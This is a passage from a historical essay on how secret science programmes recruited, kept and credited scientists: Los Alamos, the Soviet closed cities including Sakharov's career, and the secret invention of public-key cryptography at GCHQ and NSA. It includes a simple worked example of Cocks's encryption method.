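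The army also supplied staff who had no choice about working at Los Alamos. The laboratory's scientific and technical employees were on average under thirty, so most were liable to the draft. In February 1944 the War Department stopped granting deferments to employees under 22, both its own and its contractors'. The army then drafted the laboratory's youngest specialists and assigned them back to Los Alamos as soldiers in its Special Engineer Detachment. Other technically trained soldiers joined them, and by May 1945 about 29% of the detachment had college degrees. They lived in barracks, could not bring their wives even to nearby towns, and depended on military promotion for any material reward for good work. The detachment had about 1,600 members at the end of the war, roughly two-fifths of the laboratory's staff, so the laboratory kept people in good part because many of them were not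 free to leave.

### Free discussion inside the fence

Recruits with bargaining power used it to secure free discussion with their colleagues. The army normally protected secrets by compartmentalisation. Many of the scientists had seen this in other war research and vigorously opposed it. Oppenheimer blamed it for waste, frustration and error in the early bomb studies. Groves accepted a compromise that let scientists talk freely inside the laboratory in exchange for unusually strict isolation from everyone else. The army fenced and guarded the site, and from December 1943 it openly censored the mail. Until the autumn of 1944, staff could travel beyond a limited area or meet outside acquaintances only on laboratory business or in a personal emergency.

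The centre of this arrangement was a weekly colloquium open to everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Scientists who attended regularly had a nearly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins acknowledges that the colloquium was the hardest channel of communication to justify on narrow technical grounds and that it appeared to carry the greatest security risk. That fear was justified, as there were Soviet spies at the laboratory. Speakers sometimes left out numbers or militarily valuable details. The managers kept the colloquium because it maintained a sense of common effort. Oppenheimer also read out a letter there from President Roosevelt, thanking the scientists for their willingness to accept danger and personal sacrifice.

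The colloquium gave scientists an informed audience and criticism from some of the best physicists in the world, but it did not earn them a reputation outside the project. With Fermi, Bohr and Hans Bethe among the staff and visitors, physicists may have felt that the people whose opinions mattered most were already inside the project. A smaller or less distinguished covert program could not offer such an audience as easily.

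Compartmentalisation continued between the project's sites and harmed planning. Los Alamos needed to know when the factories would deliver uranium and plutonium, but the estimates it received in the summer of 1943 were vague and contradictory. Its governing board warned that sensible scheduling was impossible and that unnecessary delays would follow. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November.

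### Who left during the war and after it

Few staff left the Manhattan Project during the war, and many left once it ended. This pattern is consistent with patriotism keeping them there, but other pressures changed at the same time.

The known wartime case is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British contingent, whom Holdren's *Retrospective* calls the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. He joined because he feared a German bomb, and asked to leave in late 1944 when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its project. Two senior administrators, Edward Condon and William Dennes, had left in mid-1943. Hawkins says only that neither had fully decided to stay, but concedes that an official record omits many subjective factors, so a dispute about secrecy could have contributed to either departure.

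Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that when he left on principle, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of spying. The chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons. They agreed on a cover story that he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not see his departure as a protest. Similar cover stories could also keep historians from recognizing other resignations as protests.

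Rotblat also asked why colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany stayed on. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. Breit likewise told Weart that many project scientists wanted to pursue their scientific interests and prepare for postwar careers. He had noticed young men at the Chicago laboratory trying hard to impress visitors. Neither man was a neutral judge, because Rotblat had left in protest and Breit had moved to other war work, thinking the bomb would come too late for the war in Europe. Still, they agree that patriotism was only one of several reasons for staying.

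After the war the senior scientists left quickly. Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945. The eight men who had led the seven technical divisions, among them Fermi, Bethe and Bacher, left between 1 November 1945 and 8 February 1946, according to dates in the official *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith 1961, vol. 2). The new director, Norris Bradbury, expected the staff to fall to about a third of its wartime level.

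These departures are weak evidence about the preference for open publication, because people had many other reasons to leave. Many senior people were on leave from universities that wanted them back, and other employers offered higher salaries. Nearly all the soldiers wanted to go home. Housing was scarce, the water supply failed badly that winter, and nobody knew whether the laboratory had a future. Bradbury's forecast rested on the housing shortage and the discharge of soldiers. Truslow and Smith do report that some senior people left with strong convictions about classified work and weapons research, but a larger number were willing to keep helping to some degree.

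After the war, the laboratory had to bargain to keep its employees. It waived its salary rules case by case and adopted a new pay scale in February 1946. It offered premium wages to staff the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, where many scientists expected to learn little for the effort. It also announced that it would stop paying for departing staff to travel home after September, which forced the undecided to choose whether to stay. Some scientists turned down better offers because they were interested in the work, believed the country needed it, felt loyal to the laboratory or loved the landscape.

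The laboratory stayed open after its leaders left. Technical activity nearly stopped in the first months of peace, but experienced deputies took over most of the divisions and weapons research continued. Many of those who had left returned as consultants, and 57 outsiders attended a technical conference there in August 1946. A scientist could now teach and publish at a university while occasionally helping the weapons program, which was much easier to accept than full-time secrecy.

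Some young staff had interrupted their graduate studies and lost touch with academic life. From September 1945 the laboratory ran courses for them during working hours; 678 people attended and 134 earned college credit. The courses also disrupted the laboratory's work and made it easier for staff to leave.

### Delayed credit

The government released the Smyth Report within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The report named many of the scientists involved and described their work in some detail, which gave them a public record of it. Smyth also hoped journals would publish the withheld fission papers, at least in part, so that the authors could receive proper professional credit.

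Tate, still editor of the *Physical Review*, kept much of Breit's promise in 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on correspondence in which he proposed to print 18 withheld letters and articles. All the authors he had recently consulted were in favour. Tate reasoned that the letters were safe to publish because they contained nothing the Smyth Report had not already indicated. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the project's declassification committee, advised him that a paper belonged to its author and that an editor had no legal duty to ask permission, but that asking would be prudent.

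The April issue carried two letters on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941. They kept their priority despite the five-year delay, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. This outcome was unusually good, because the discovery was among the most important in the field, the journal already had their earliest papers, and the bomb had made plutonium famous.

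Project scientists also wanted a wider release. In February 1946 Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Bacher and four others signed a statement recommending that the army publish useful scientific and technical information wherever national security allowed. Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes former project scientists' campaign over scientific freedom as one of the first major attempts by American scientists to organise and lobby for specific political action. They had accepted secrecy during the war, and many resisted it once the war ended. Delayed publication could only partly satisfy them, because it suited basic science far better than bomb design, which the government still kept secret.

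## Soviet secret science and the closed cities

After the war, Manhattan Project scientists could return to universities and publish. Soviet physicists had less freedom to publish even outside secret work, because in 1947 their government extended secrecy rules to open research. The government could also assign graduates to weapons laboratories, order senior scientists to join them, and control who left. The Soviet case therefore helps show how much scientists' preference for publishing matters when they can hardly refuse secret work, and whether scientists recruited this way do the work well.

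### The secrecy rules of 1947

Under a 1926 list of state secrets, a discovery or invention was secret only if one of two high state bodies declared it so. On 8 June 1947 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, reversed this by making all research in science, technology and the economy a state secret until it was finished and approved for publication. A decree the next day made people legally responsible for disclosing such secrets or losing documents that contained them. Even classical philologists and scholars of Buddhism now needed special permission to publish (Bukharin and Karpyuk 2020, *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period*).

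In July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ended the foreign-language editions of three Soviet science journals, saying they gave foreign intelligence services a full picture of Soviet results. In an accompanying note, party officials also complained that some scholars wanted to appear in these journals because they judged their own work by its recognition abroad, which the officials called servility. The officials were attacking the normal way scientists gain priority, and they would have had little reason to do so if few Soviet scientists had cared about it.

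The rules also reduced what a scientist gave up by entering secret work. A biologist in Stern's study who turned down a job with a publication ban could usually take another job without one, whereas a Soviet physicist who stayed out of the weapons program still needed permission for every paper. Because the restrictions made open work less attractive, the state probably found it easier to recruit scientists into secret work.

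### Vavilov's letters to Stalin

In the spring of 1948 the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, which ran the leading Soviet research institutes, wrote to Stalin about a new secrecy rule. A government resolution of 1 March had classified "large scientific works" in modern physics, and Vavilov complained that nobody could tell which works were large. He proposed withholding physics with a military use, physics important to industry, and results that mattered for medicine or agriculture, and leaving the Academy free to publish the rest. Krivonosov (2000), in *S.I. Vavilov's manuscript letter to Stalin*, finds it telling that such a question had to go to the country's top leaders.

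Vavilov's main example was cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. Soviet physicists had published 18 reports on them in 1946 and 1947, and about 20 more were awaiting a decision. Vavilov argued that secrecy kept other Soviet scientists from using these results in time and almost eliminated serious criticism of them. Groups in several countries were using the same methods and making the same discoveries within months of one another, so Soviet science would lose its lead if publication was delayed.

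Merton and David attributed the same benefits to open publication, but Vavilov described them as benefits to the state. His letter to Stalin is poor evidence of what physicists felt, because he could hardly have said that they wanted personal credit. The some 20 reports awaiting publication are better evidence, because physicists had prepared them without knowing whether they could be published.

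In a second letter, which survives only as an undated draft, Vavilov asked for less. He suggested that a committee of leading experts approve articles and lectures on atomic nuclei and cosmic rays, much as Breit's committee had done for American fission papers in 1940. He also warned that total secrecy made it hard to attract young people to the field.

The abstract of *Revisiting the History of Introduction of Scientific Censorship in the USSR* calls Vavilov's attempts unsuccessful, since later resolutions tightened state control. Bukharin and Karpyuk agree that the first letter seems to have had no effect, but find that the Academy won small concessions over the next three years. In 1949 the party's propaganda department was willing in principle to let Academy journals keep printing foreign authors if someone checked their politics. In 1951 the Academy's leaders approved open practical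 training in radiochemistry, although the equipment for it was secret. That October the humanities and social science institutes, but not the natural science ones, gained the right to decide for themselves whether a manuscript needed a secrecy examination.

Physicists nevertheless kept publishing. In 1950 the Academy's publishing house produced 164% of its planned output in physics and mathematics, compared with 32% in economics and law. These figures measure volume against a plan and do not show which results researchers had to leave out. Mathematicians continued to cite foreign papers until about the middle of 1952. The wish to publish thus survived severe pressure and had some success, mostly for work far from weapons. These documents contain no sign that it slowed the bomb program.

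### How the weapons laboratories found staff

The program's main sites were closed cities, towns built around secret work. Arzamas-16, founded in 1946 at Sarov, about 500 kilometres from Moscow, was the first centre for designing nuclear weapons. Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals, became the second. The cities were missing from maps, and officials referred to them by a postal number and the name of a provincial centre that might be hundreds of kilometres away. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the cities copied their isolation and coded language from the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps. Gulag prisoners also did much of the building.

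Most young scientists arrived by assignment. Bukharin (1999), in *Stewards and Custodians*, describes how the weapons facilities sent the Ministry of Education a yearly list of the specialists they needed. The ministry filled the places with the best graduates of leading technical universities, who then had to stay for at least several years. Pavlovsky (1991), in *Воспоминания разных лет*, recalls starting at Arzamas-16 in late 1951 straight from Kharkov University. Valsky (2005), in *100 месяцев в Челябинске-40*, recounts being assigned from university to the plutonium works at Chelyabinsk-40 in February 1953 and working there until June 1961.

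Los Alamos had been short of junior scientists, partly because it could not send recruiters to universities. The Soviet weapons laboratories avoided this problem because a ministry chose their recruits, so they did not need to advertise or explain the work. They still relied on open universities to train students and show who was talented. The closed cities had their own technical colleges, but according to Oleg Bukharin these existed mainly to train engineers, and the laboratories looked outside the cities for new scientists.

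The state also made arrested scientists and engineers work on weapons and industrial projects in prison laboratories known as *sharashki*. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* traces these laboratories to the Bolsheviks' distrust of specialists who had trained before the revolution. The government needed their experience, so it accused them of sabotage and put them to work under guard. The alternative was usually an ordinary labour camp, so a laboratory was attractive whether or not its inmates could publish.

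After the war, the atomic project also employed German specialists. Some, such as the chemist Max Volmer, came with a group of colleagues. Some had contracts and others came from prisoner-of-war camps, but they could not go home when they chose. The state still rewarded them, making Nikolaus Riehl, who led work on producing uranium metal, a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours.

### Sakharov's career

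Andrei Sakharov, later famous as a dissident, went through most stages of this system. After the war he was a young theorist under Igor Tamm at the Academy's physics institute in Moscow. He turned down invitations to join the atomic project in 1946 and 1947, apparently without punishment. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he did not want to leave fundamental science or Tamm. His reasons resemble the wish to continue one's own research, which in Stern's data seemed to matter at least as much as permission to publish.

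In June 1948 the government assigned Tamm and several of his students, including Sakharov, to work on a hydrogen bomb. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, on sakharov.space, quotes Sakharov's memoirs, in which he wrote that this time "nobody bothered to ask my consent". The assignment also removed one of his reasons for refusing, since he could now stay with Tamm only by doing weapons work.

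Sakharov could still refuse some things. That autumn he declined a security general's invitation to join the Communist Party, citing the arrests of innocent people and the brutal treatment of the peasants. He was too valuable to the project to be punished. But in early 1949 Lavrenty Beria, the feared former security chief who ran the atomic project, personally asked him to transfer to Arzamas-16, and he could not refuse. He moved there in March 1950.

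The authorities thought one colleague in Tamm's group politically unreliable and left him in Moscow. He writes in *Bygone days* that he was "only too glad" to stay. With Tamm and Sakharov gone, he had little classified work and could follow his own interests. His account suggests that some people would have avoided the closed cities, given the choice.

At Arzamas-16, which its physicists called the Installation, Sakharov received an enormous salary by Soviet standards and half of a comfortable cottage for his family. In June 1953 he was awarded a doctorate for his secret results without defending a dissertation. In October, two months after the successful test of his hydrogen bomb design, the Academy of Sciences elected him a full member at the age of 32, skipping the usual intermediate rank. At the end of the year a secret resolution gave him a Stalin Prize, with a large sum of money, a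 car and a country house. A secret decree in January 1954 made him a Hero of Socialist Labour.

This was internal recognition, credit given inside a secret organisation in place of public credit, and some of it had value outside the closed cities. Any Soviet scientist would respect an academician's title without knowing how its holder had earned it. But outsiders could not inspect the work, so they had to trust the people who had seen it. Three senior weapons scientists vouched for Sakharov in this way, ranking him first in the world in his field.

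Secret degrees had a similar weakness, since the holder gained the title but open papers could not build on the thesis or credit its author. Bukharin and Karpyuk reproduce a 1951 instruction that required an expert to certify that a manuscript for open publication cited only open theses.

Scientists in the closed cities could build a reputation without publishing papers. Pavlovsky recalls that when he first met Sakharov in late 1951, people already told legends about his talent and credited him with the hydrogen bomb. Pavlovsky wrote this 40 years later, when Sakharov was world-famous, so he may have exaggerated Sakharov's early reputation.

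Sakharov also believed in the work. The American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* quotes a passage in which he called the work "horrible and inhuman" but said he felt like a soldier in a scientific war. He later admitted that he needed to justify the cause because he had invested so much of himself in it.

Some of Sakharov's secret research eventually became public. In 1950 he and Tamm proposed using magnetic fields to confine hot gas in a fusion reactor, a possible source of peaceful energy. The government at first treated the idea as weapons-related, but Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, disclosed it on a visit to Britain in 1956. Sakharov's 1951 work on the theory appeared in print in 1958. As with Seaborg's plutonium letters, he still received credit for important basic science despite the delay.

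Sakharov, one of the program's best scientists, stayed for 18 years despite the ban on publishing. In 1968 the authorities declared him politically unreliable and removed him from secret work.

### Bringing people in and keeping them there

The Soviet state brought people into secret work through assignments, summonses and arrests, and used fences, passes and permits to keep them there. An employer that can force people to join has no shortage of recruits, even if nobody likes its terms. Stopping people from leaving protects the secret and keeps experienced teams together, but it doesn't attract recruits and may deter those who still have a choice.

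Exit control was strictest at the beginning, when residents could leave only for exceptional reasons, such as the death of a close relative or urgent medical treatment, according to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*. They had to declare their route, promise secrecy and use a cover story. The authorities relaxed the rules in 1954 and introduced long-term passes in 1957, which at first allowed one trip a week. A resident who came back late could lose the pass for three months.

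Some scientists also left permanently. Tamm returned to academic work in Moscow after the 1953 test, and Valsky left Chelyabinsk-40 in 1961. The laboratories kept working as the rules loosened, so by then they probably did not depend on strict confinement.

Privileges did much to attract scientists to the closed cities. Residents had higher pay, generally free housing, and a better choice of food and consumer goods than people elsewhere. In their introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), the analysts Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal credit this standard of living with attracting top graduates from the most prestigious universities. A graduate facing a compulsory first posting may have been happy to get a closed city. Assignment and attraction both brought scientists there, and their effects are hard to separate in hindsight.

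Force cannot make a person have a good idea, but conscripted scientists can still do original work. In August 1948, about two months after he was conscripted, Sakharov proposed the layered design that became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. He was still in Moscow and had received none of his later rewards. Curiosity, Tamm's company and a belief that the country needed the bomb were apparently enough to motivate him. One brilliant man's career cannot show how well conscripted scientists usually work.

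### What secrecy cost in quality

Weapons physics did well under secrecy. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a better measure of scientific quality than the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, because espionage had helped the atomic project. Soviet physicists began with a hydrogen bomb design that drew on information spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project, but Sakharov concluded that the design held little promise. A bomb built to his own design exploded with a force of 400 kilotons in August 1953. The United States had set off a larger laboratory device nine months earlier, but the Soviet bomb was the first suitable for use as a weapon.

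Unlike most secret projects, the weapons program had the state's highest priority, a concentration of excellent physicists, and test explosions that showed plainly whether a design worked. The criticism that Vavilov wanted to preserve was more valuable in most other fields, which have no such check.

Soviet genetics and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, fell badly behind, mainly because the authorities attacked both fields as ideologically false and persecuted their scientists. Physics nearly received the same treatment. In June 1952 the navy's newspaper attacked "reactionary Einsteinism", and that December eleven physicists, including Sakharov and Tamm, wrote to Beria in protest, telling him that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. The purge they feared never came. Physics was more secret than genetics but did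 better, largely because the state needed it for weapons, so comparing the two fields is weak evidence of how much secrecy harms research.

Administrative burdens are easier to trace to secrecy. Siddiqi's *The materiality of secrets* describes a "parasitic bureaucracy" of workplace secrecy offices and closed library collections that had no purpose apart from secrecy. The government even hid information from its own planners. *Secret Leviathan*, a history based on Soviet archives, recounts that the ministries of the armed forces and state security sent the Finance Ministry only financial summaries, without the number of people they employed. Despite this wasted effort, the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States by the early 1970s. The loss may have been larger in open fields such as cosmic-ray physics, but Vavilov could only predict it and nobody seems to have measured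 it.

### When pay and compulsion collapsed

The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed most of what had kept scientists in the closed cities. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and nuclear experts sometimes went months without pay. The system of assigning graduates to jobs had also collapsed by the early 1990s. If scientists had deeply resented the bans on publishing, and only privilege and force had contained that resentment, many should then have left for open research.

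Many people left, but the institutes kept large staffs. Young specialists went into trade, banking and local businesses, and a warhead factory in Arzamas-16 lost about 30% of its workforce within several years. In 1998, the design institute there still employed 18,000 to 20,000 people, and the one at Chelyabinsk-70 employed 11,000. The clearest change, according to figures Oleg Bukharin cites, was that young researchers had nearly disappeared.

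| Share of researchers at the design institutes | 1985 | 1990 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16, under 30 | 10.4% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Arzamas-16, over 50 | 20.1% | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| Chelyabinsk-70, under 30 | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Chelyabinsk-70, over 50 | 29.3% | 46.5% | 54.7% |

The decline had started before 1991, so the collapse of pay cannot explain all of it. Oleg Bukharin attributes the later departures to poor prospects, lower prestige, low salaries, decaying equipment, and worse housing and health care. He does not list restrictions on publishing, although he says that working at a secret facility put young people off. An American official told him of a poll in which no high-school student in Chelyabinsk-70 expected a future inside the closed city. Many older staff stayed past retirement age because their pensions were small and irregular.

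The state later rebuilt some recruitment by other means. Arzamas-16's college began training scientists. Young specialists who joined a nuclear facility straight from college also received relief from military service. About 180 joined the Arzamas-16 institute in 1998, far more than in the preceding years.

Tikhonov surveyed five nuclear cities in these years and found that more than 62% of employees earned less than $50 a month and 58% of experts had second jobs, but only 14% wanted to work outside Russia. At three missile enterprises, 25% wanted to work outside Russia, and 21% said that they would work in another country's military complex. In 1992 the authorities took a group of missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane bound for North Korea. This is the only known attempt by a large group to leave for foreign military work. Pikayev told Dawn (*Leftover nuclear nightmares*, 2001)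 that many scientists had left the closed cities but had gone to the West.

Western governments tried to give these experts a reason to stay. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in Moscow in 1992, matched former weapons scientists with Western grants for civilian research. By 1998 about 7,000 leading researchers from the nuclear complex were working on its projects. Most were senior, so the grants did little to make up for the shortage of young researchers.

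Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether such grants worked by surveying over 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. The atomic energy ministry refused them access to its sites, so the sample leaves out the weapons designers of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that 21% were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) likewise reports that one-fifth would consider it. Scientists with a background in weapons research were no more or less willing than others.

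Only 12% of scientists who had received a Western grant were willing to go to North Korea, compared with 25% of those who had not. Ball concluded that the grant programs worked. The grants may well have helped, but the scientists who won them were probably also better connected and had more choices, which would have made them less interested in North Korea even without the grants. The respondents welcomed their new contacts with foreign colleagues, but most also favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

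## Secret cryptography at NSA and GCHQ

The mathematicians who make and break codes at NSA and GCHQ can refuse secret work or leave it when they choose, which Soviet weapons scientists could seldom do. Anyone dissatisfied could move to a university or to one of the trading firms that hired codebreakers. The two agencies are therefore the longest peacetime test of whether people will keep accepting secrecy in a free labour market.

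The US National Security Agency (NSA) dates from 1952. Its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Cheltenham, grew out of the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. Officials once said so little about NSA that people joked its initials stood for "No Such Agency". Today both agencies advertise for staff but keep their results and methods secret.

NSA calls itself the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States but does not publish how many it employs. An official of the American Mathematical Society estimated in 2013 that NSA hired 30 to 40 a year, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Shrug over the NSA Hacking*. At that rate, an agency with about 36,000 employees needs only a few dozen new mathematicians a year to accept its terms.

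### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which armed forces delivered by courier at great expense. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, recounts that in 1969 the British military asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look for a cheaper way. In January 1970 Ellis proved that the sender and recipient did not need to share a secret at all. The recipient could publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different key for decoding them. But his proof relied on impossibly large tables of numbers and gave no practical method.

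GCHQ's mathematicians spent more than three years looking for a method of non-secret encryption. Clifford Cocks, who had given up a doctorate in number theory, joined in September 1973. About six weeks later his mentor described the problem to him, and he solved it that evening. His solution, in Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard.

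In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two primes, P and Q, and sends out their product N. The sender raises the message M to the power N, divides by N, and transmits the remainder C. With the primes 5 and 7, for example, N is 35. If the message is 3, the sender calculates 3³⁵, divides by 35, and transmits the remainder, 12.

The recipient then needs two more numbers, P′ and Q′. P × P′ must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and Q × Q′ must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. Here P′ is 5 and Q′ is 3. Dividing 12⁵ by 7 leaves 3, and dividing 12³ by 5 also leaves 3. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 3, the original message. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 12 can recover the message this way only after factoring 35 into 5 and 7, which becomes impractical when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

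Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, tried to find a flaw in the idea and found other methods instead. In the simplest, two people openly agree on numbers x and q. One picks a secret number a, the other picks a secret number b, and they exchange the remainders when xᵃ and xᵇ are divided by q. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

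Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University knew nothing of this work when they proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in 1977 with the method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA. The dates below come mainly from the references in Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an internal account he wrote in 1987.

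| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public and private keys | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Over 6 years |
| Encryption that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Over 3 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, by 1975; paper in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 1 to 3 years from the idea; 3 months from the paper |
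| Encryption that relies on the "knapsack" problem | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

GCHQ's lead shrank with each discovery, and its staff underestimated how fast. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a secret paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their proposal work. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner, a historian at NSA's history centre, dates their solution to about a month later. The knapsack schemes were a smaller loss to GCHQ, because they turned out to be insecure.

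The early dates come from GCHQ itself, and some historians have objected that it released only electronic versions of the papers. Campbell (1999) reports these objections in *Going to war over prime numbers* but adds that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim as probably correct in substance. Bomgardner describes an NSA memorandum of October 1976 that refers to a top-secret paper Williamson wrote in 1974, so GCHQ is unlikely to have made up the story later.

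### Living without the credit

Diffie, Hellman, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman became famous, while the three British cryptographers could not tell even their former colleagues that they had been first. Cocks could discuss his discovery with his wife only because she also worked at GCHQ. He later told Singh, "You don't get involved in this business for public recognition." Williamson said he had accepted the situation and got on with his life.

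Both men gave these interviews after the story had come out, when it was easier to be gracious about it. They had also chosen secret work, and people who badly wanted fame would probably not have applied. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says he left his doctorate because he did not want to spend years reaching the point where he could do something useful, and that GCHQ was one of the few employers that offered anything close to pure mathematics. He also mentions "some reassurance about being in the shadows".

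The three seem to have cared about credit, though not enough to leave. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block it, but his managers overruled him. Colleagues inside the secret world had often credited Ellis with Williamson's key exchange because Ellis had explained it to them, and he used his 1987 history to reaffirm that the credit was Williamson's.

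Ellis also had to deny his discovery to Diffie, who was famous for it. Diffie had heard rumours, and in September 1982 he visited Ellis in Cheltenham and asked him how he had invented public-key cryptography. In the secret memo that Bomgardner quotes, Ellis wrote that he had answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" In Singh's warmer version, Ellis conceded that "you people did much more with it than we did". Ellis wrote the memo for his employer, which gave him a reason to record the firmer answer.

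GCHQ considered announcing the work in 1984, when it wanted to win the trust of new customers. It dropped the plan after the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. Cocks described the work in public in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. It had been kept secret for 24 years, while Seaborg's plutonium letters were withheld for five.

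NSA added all three men to its Hall of Honor in 2021, but NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the factoring method that Ellis attributed to Cocks. In open science, the name on the first paper would normally prevent such an error.

### Journals, prizes and puzzles

Cryptographers who worked in secret had some of the benefits of publication. Ellis wrote that he had "published" his proof in 1970, meaning he had circulated it as a classified report. He argued that closed communities of cryptographers could offer enough professional contact to keep the quality of work high.

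NSA deliberately created much of this contact. In *Establishment of an NSA Technical Journal*, Jaffe (1954) proposed a classified journal, partly to give technical staff a feeling of professionalism and to encourage them to record significant advances. The journal first appeared in April 1956 and had about 650 readers a year later. *Collected Editorials of Sydney Fairbanks* (Fairbanks, 1966) describes the journal from its first editor's perspective. Experts refereed the articles, as at an ordinary journal, but readers had to certify that they had destroyed their copies. Up to a third of the promised articles never appeared, mostly because of classification problems.

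The journal spread ideas better than it gave credit for them. Fairbanks noted that nobody had yet written an article for it on advanced new work, and thought it natural that researchers would tell their colleagues about such work at once instead of waiting for a quarterly. He declined to print authors' biographies but agreed to print their telephone extensions so that readers could call them. A young cryptographer could become known to several hundred colleagues this way, but not to a future outside employer.

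NSA's internal mathematics society has also run a yearly essay contest since 1959 and named a mathematician of the year since 1978. It has a hall of fame for retirees, according to the agency's *The Crypto-Mathematics Institute Has the Formula* (2005).

NSA offered university mathematicians sabbaticals of 9 to 24 months. On a recruiting page, the agency answered the question "Will I still be able to publish my work?" by saying that its in-house journal was one outlet. Visitors needed clearance to publish related work elsewhere, even after they left, and could never report classified techniques. The agency promised to match their university salary and help with moving or housing, but offered no extra pay for secrecy. Los Alamos had set salaries by much the same rule, "no loss no gain".

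The work itself was a large part of the appeal. In *Breach of Trust* (Bohannon, 2015), a mathematician who had repeatedly set aside university research to work for NSA said that recruiters promised "incredibly hard and interesting puzzles all day". He also felt morally obliged to help after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NSA tries to reach such people young by supporting mathematics clubs and summer camps in schools, judging science fairs, and placing representatives at universities. Its head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that the earlier it made contact with students, the better its chance of hiring them. A student who meets NSA before publishing anything has less of an academic reputation to give up.

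Cocks saw one advantage in having no public credit to compete for. He said people at GCHQ share unfinished work and don't much care who solves the problem, whereas nobody at a university seminar presents a half-baked idea that doesn't work. He added that academics who move into intelligence need training to work this way. The lack of competition for credit may therefore offset some of the productivity lost to secrecy, at least inside a team that can talk freely.

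### The price of half a secret job

Since 2005 GCHQ has also hired mathematicians through the Heilbronn Institute, which it set up with the University of Bristol. Its postdoctoral fellows spend half their time on classified research and half on mathematics of their own choice, which they may publish in the usual way. The institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships in Pure Mathematics, Data Science, and Quantum Computing* lists a salary of £46,982 to £53,753 outside London for three-year posts starting in October 2026, including a £3,500 supplement "in recognition of the distinctive nature of these Fellowships".

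Without the £3,500 supplement, the range would be £43,482 to £50,253, so the supplement raises pay by 8% at the bottom and 7% at the top. If all of it compensates for the secret half of the job, GCHQ pays 14% to 16% more for a secret hour than for an open one. That is close to the 15% raise implied by Stern's estimate for non-academic biologists, and about half of the 31% implied by his better-known figure.

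The supplement probably compensates fellows for more than the loss of publications. They must pass the government's most intrusive security vetting, accept limits on travel, and avoid discussing the classified work even in general terms. The job's other benefits partly make up for these restrictions, including the kind of freedom Stern's biologists seemed to value. Heilbronn fellows choose their own projects, whereas many postdocs work on a professor's. They also have no required teaching and receive £2,500 a year for research expenses.

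An employer could have to pay much more than double the supplement to fill a fully secret post. A fellow who publishes half as much can still build a reputation and return to a university, but one who publishes nothing for three years may not be able to.

GCHQ has not had to raise the supplement since at least 2012, when an advertisement, *Heilbronn Research Fellows in Quantum Information*, offered the same £3,500 for the same division of time. Inflation has since reduced its value by roughly a third. Meanwhile the institute has grown from more than 30 fellows, according to an older University of Bristol profile, to about 50. It employed American, Canadian and Australian citizens in 2012 but now accepts applications only from British and dual British nationals, so it has been choosing from a narrower group.

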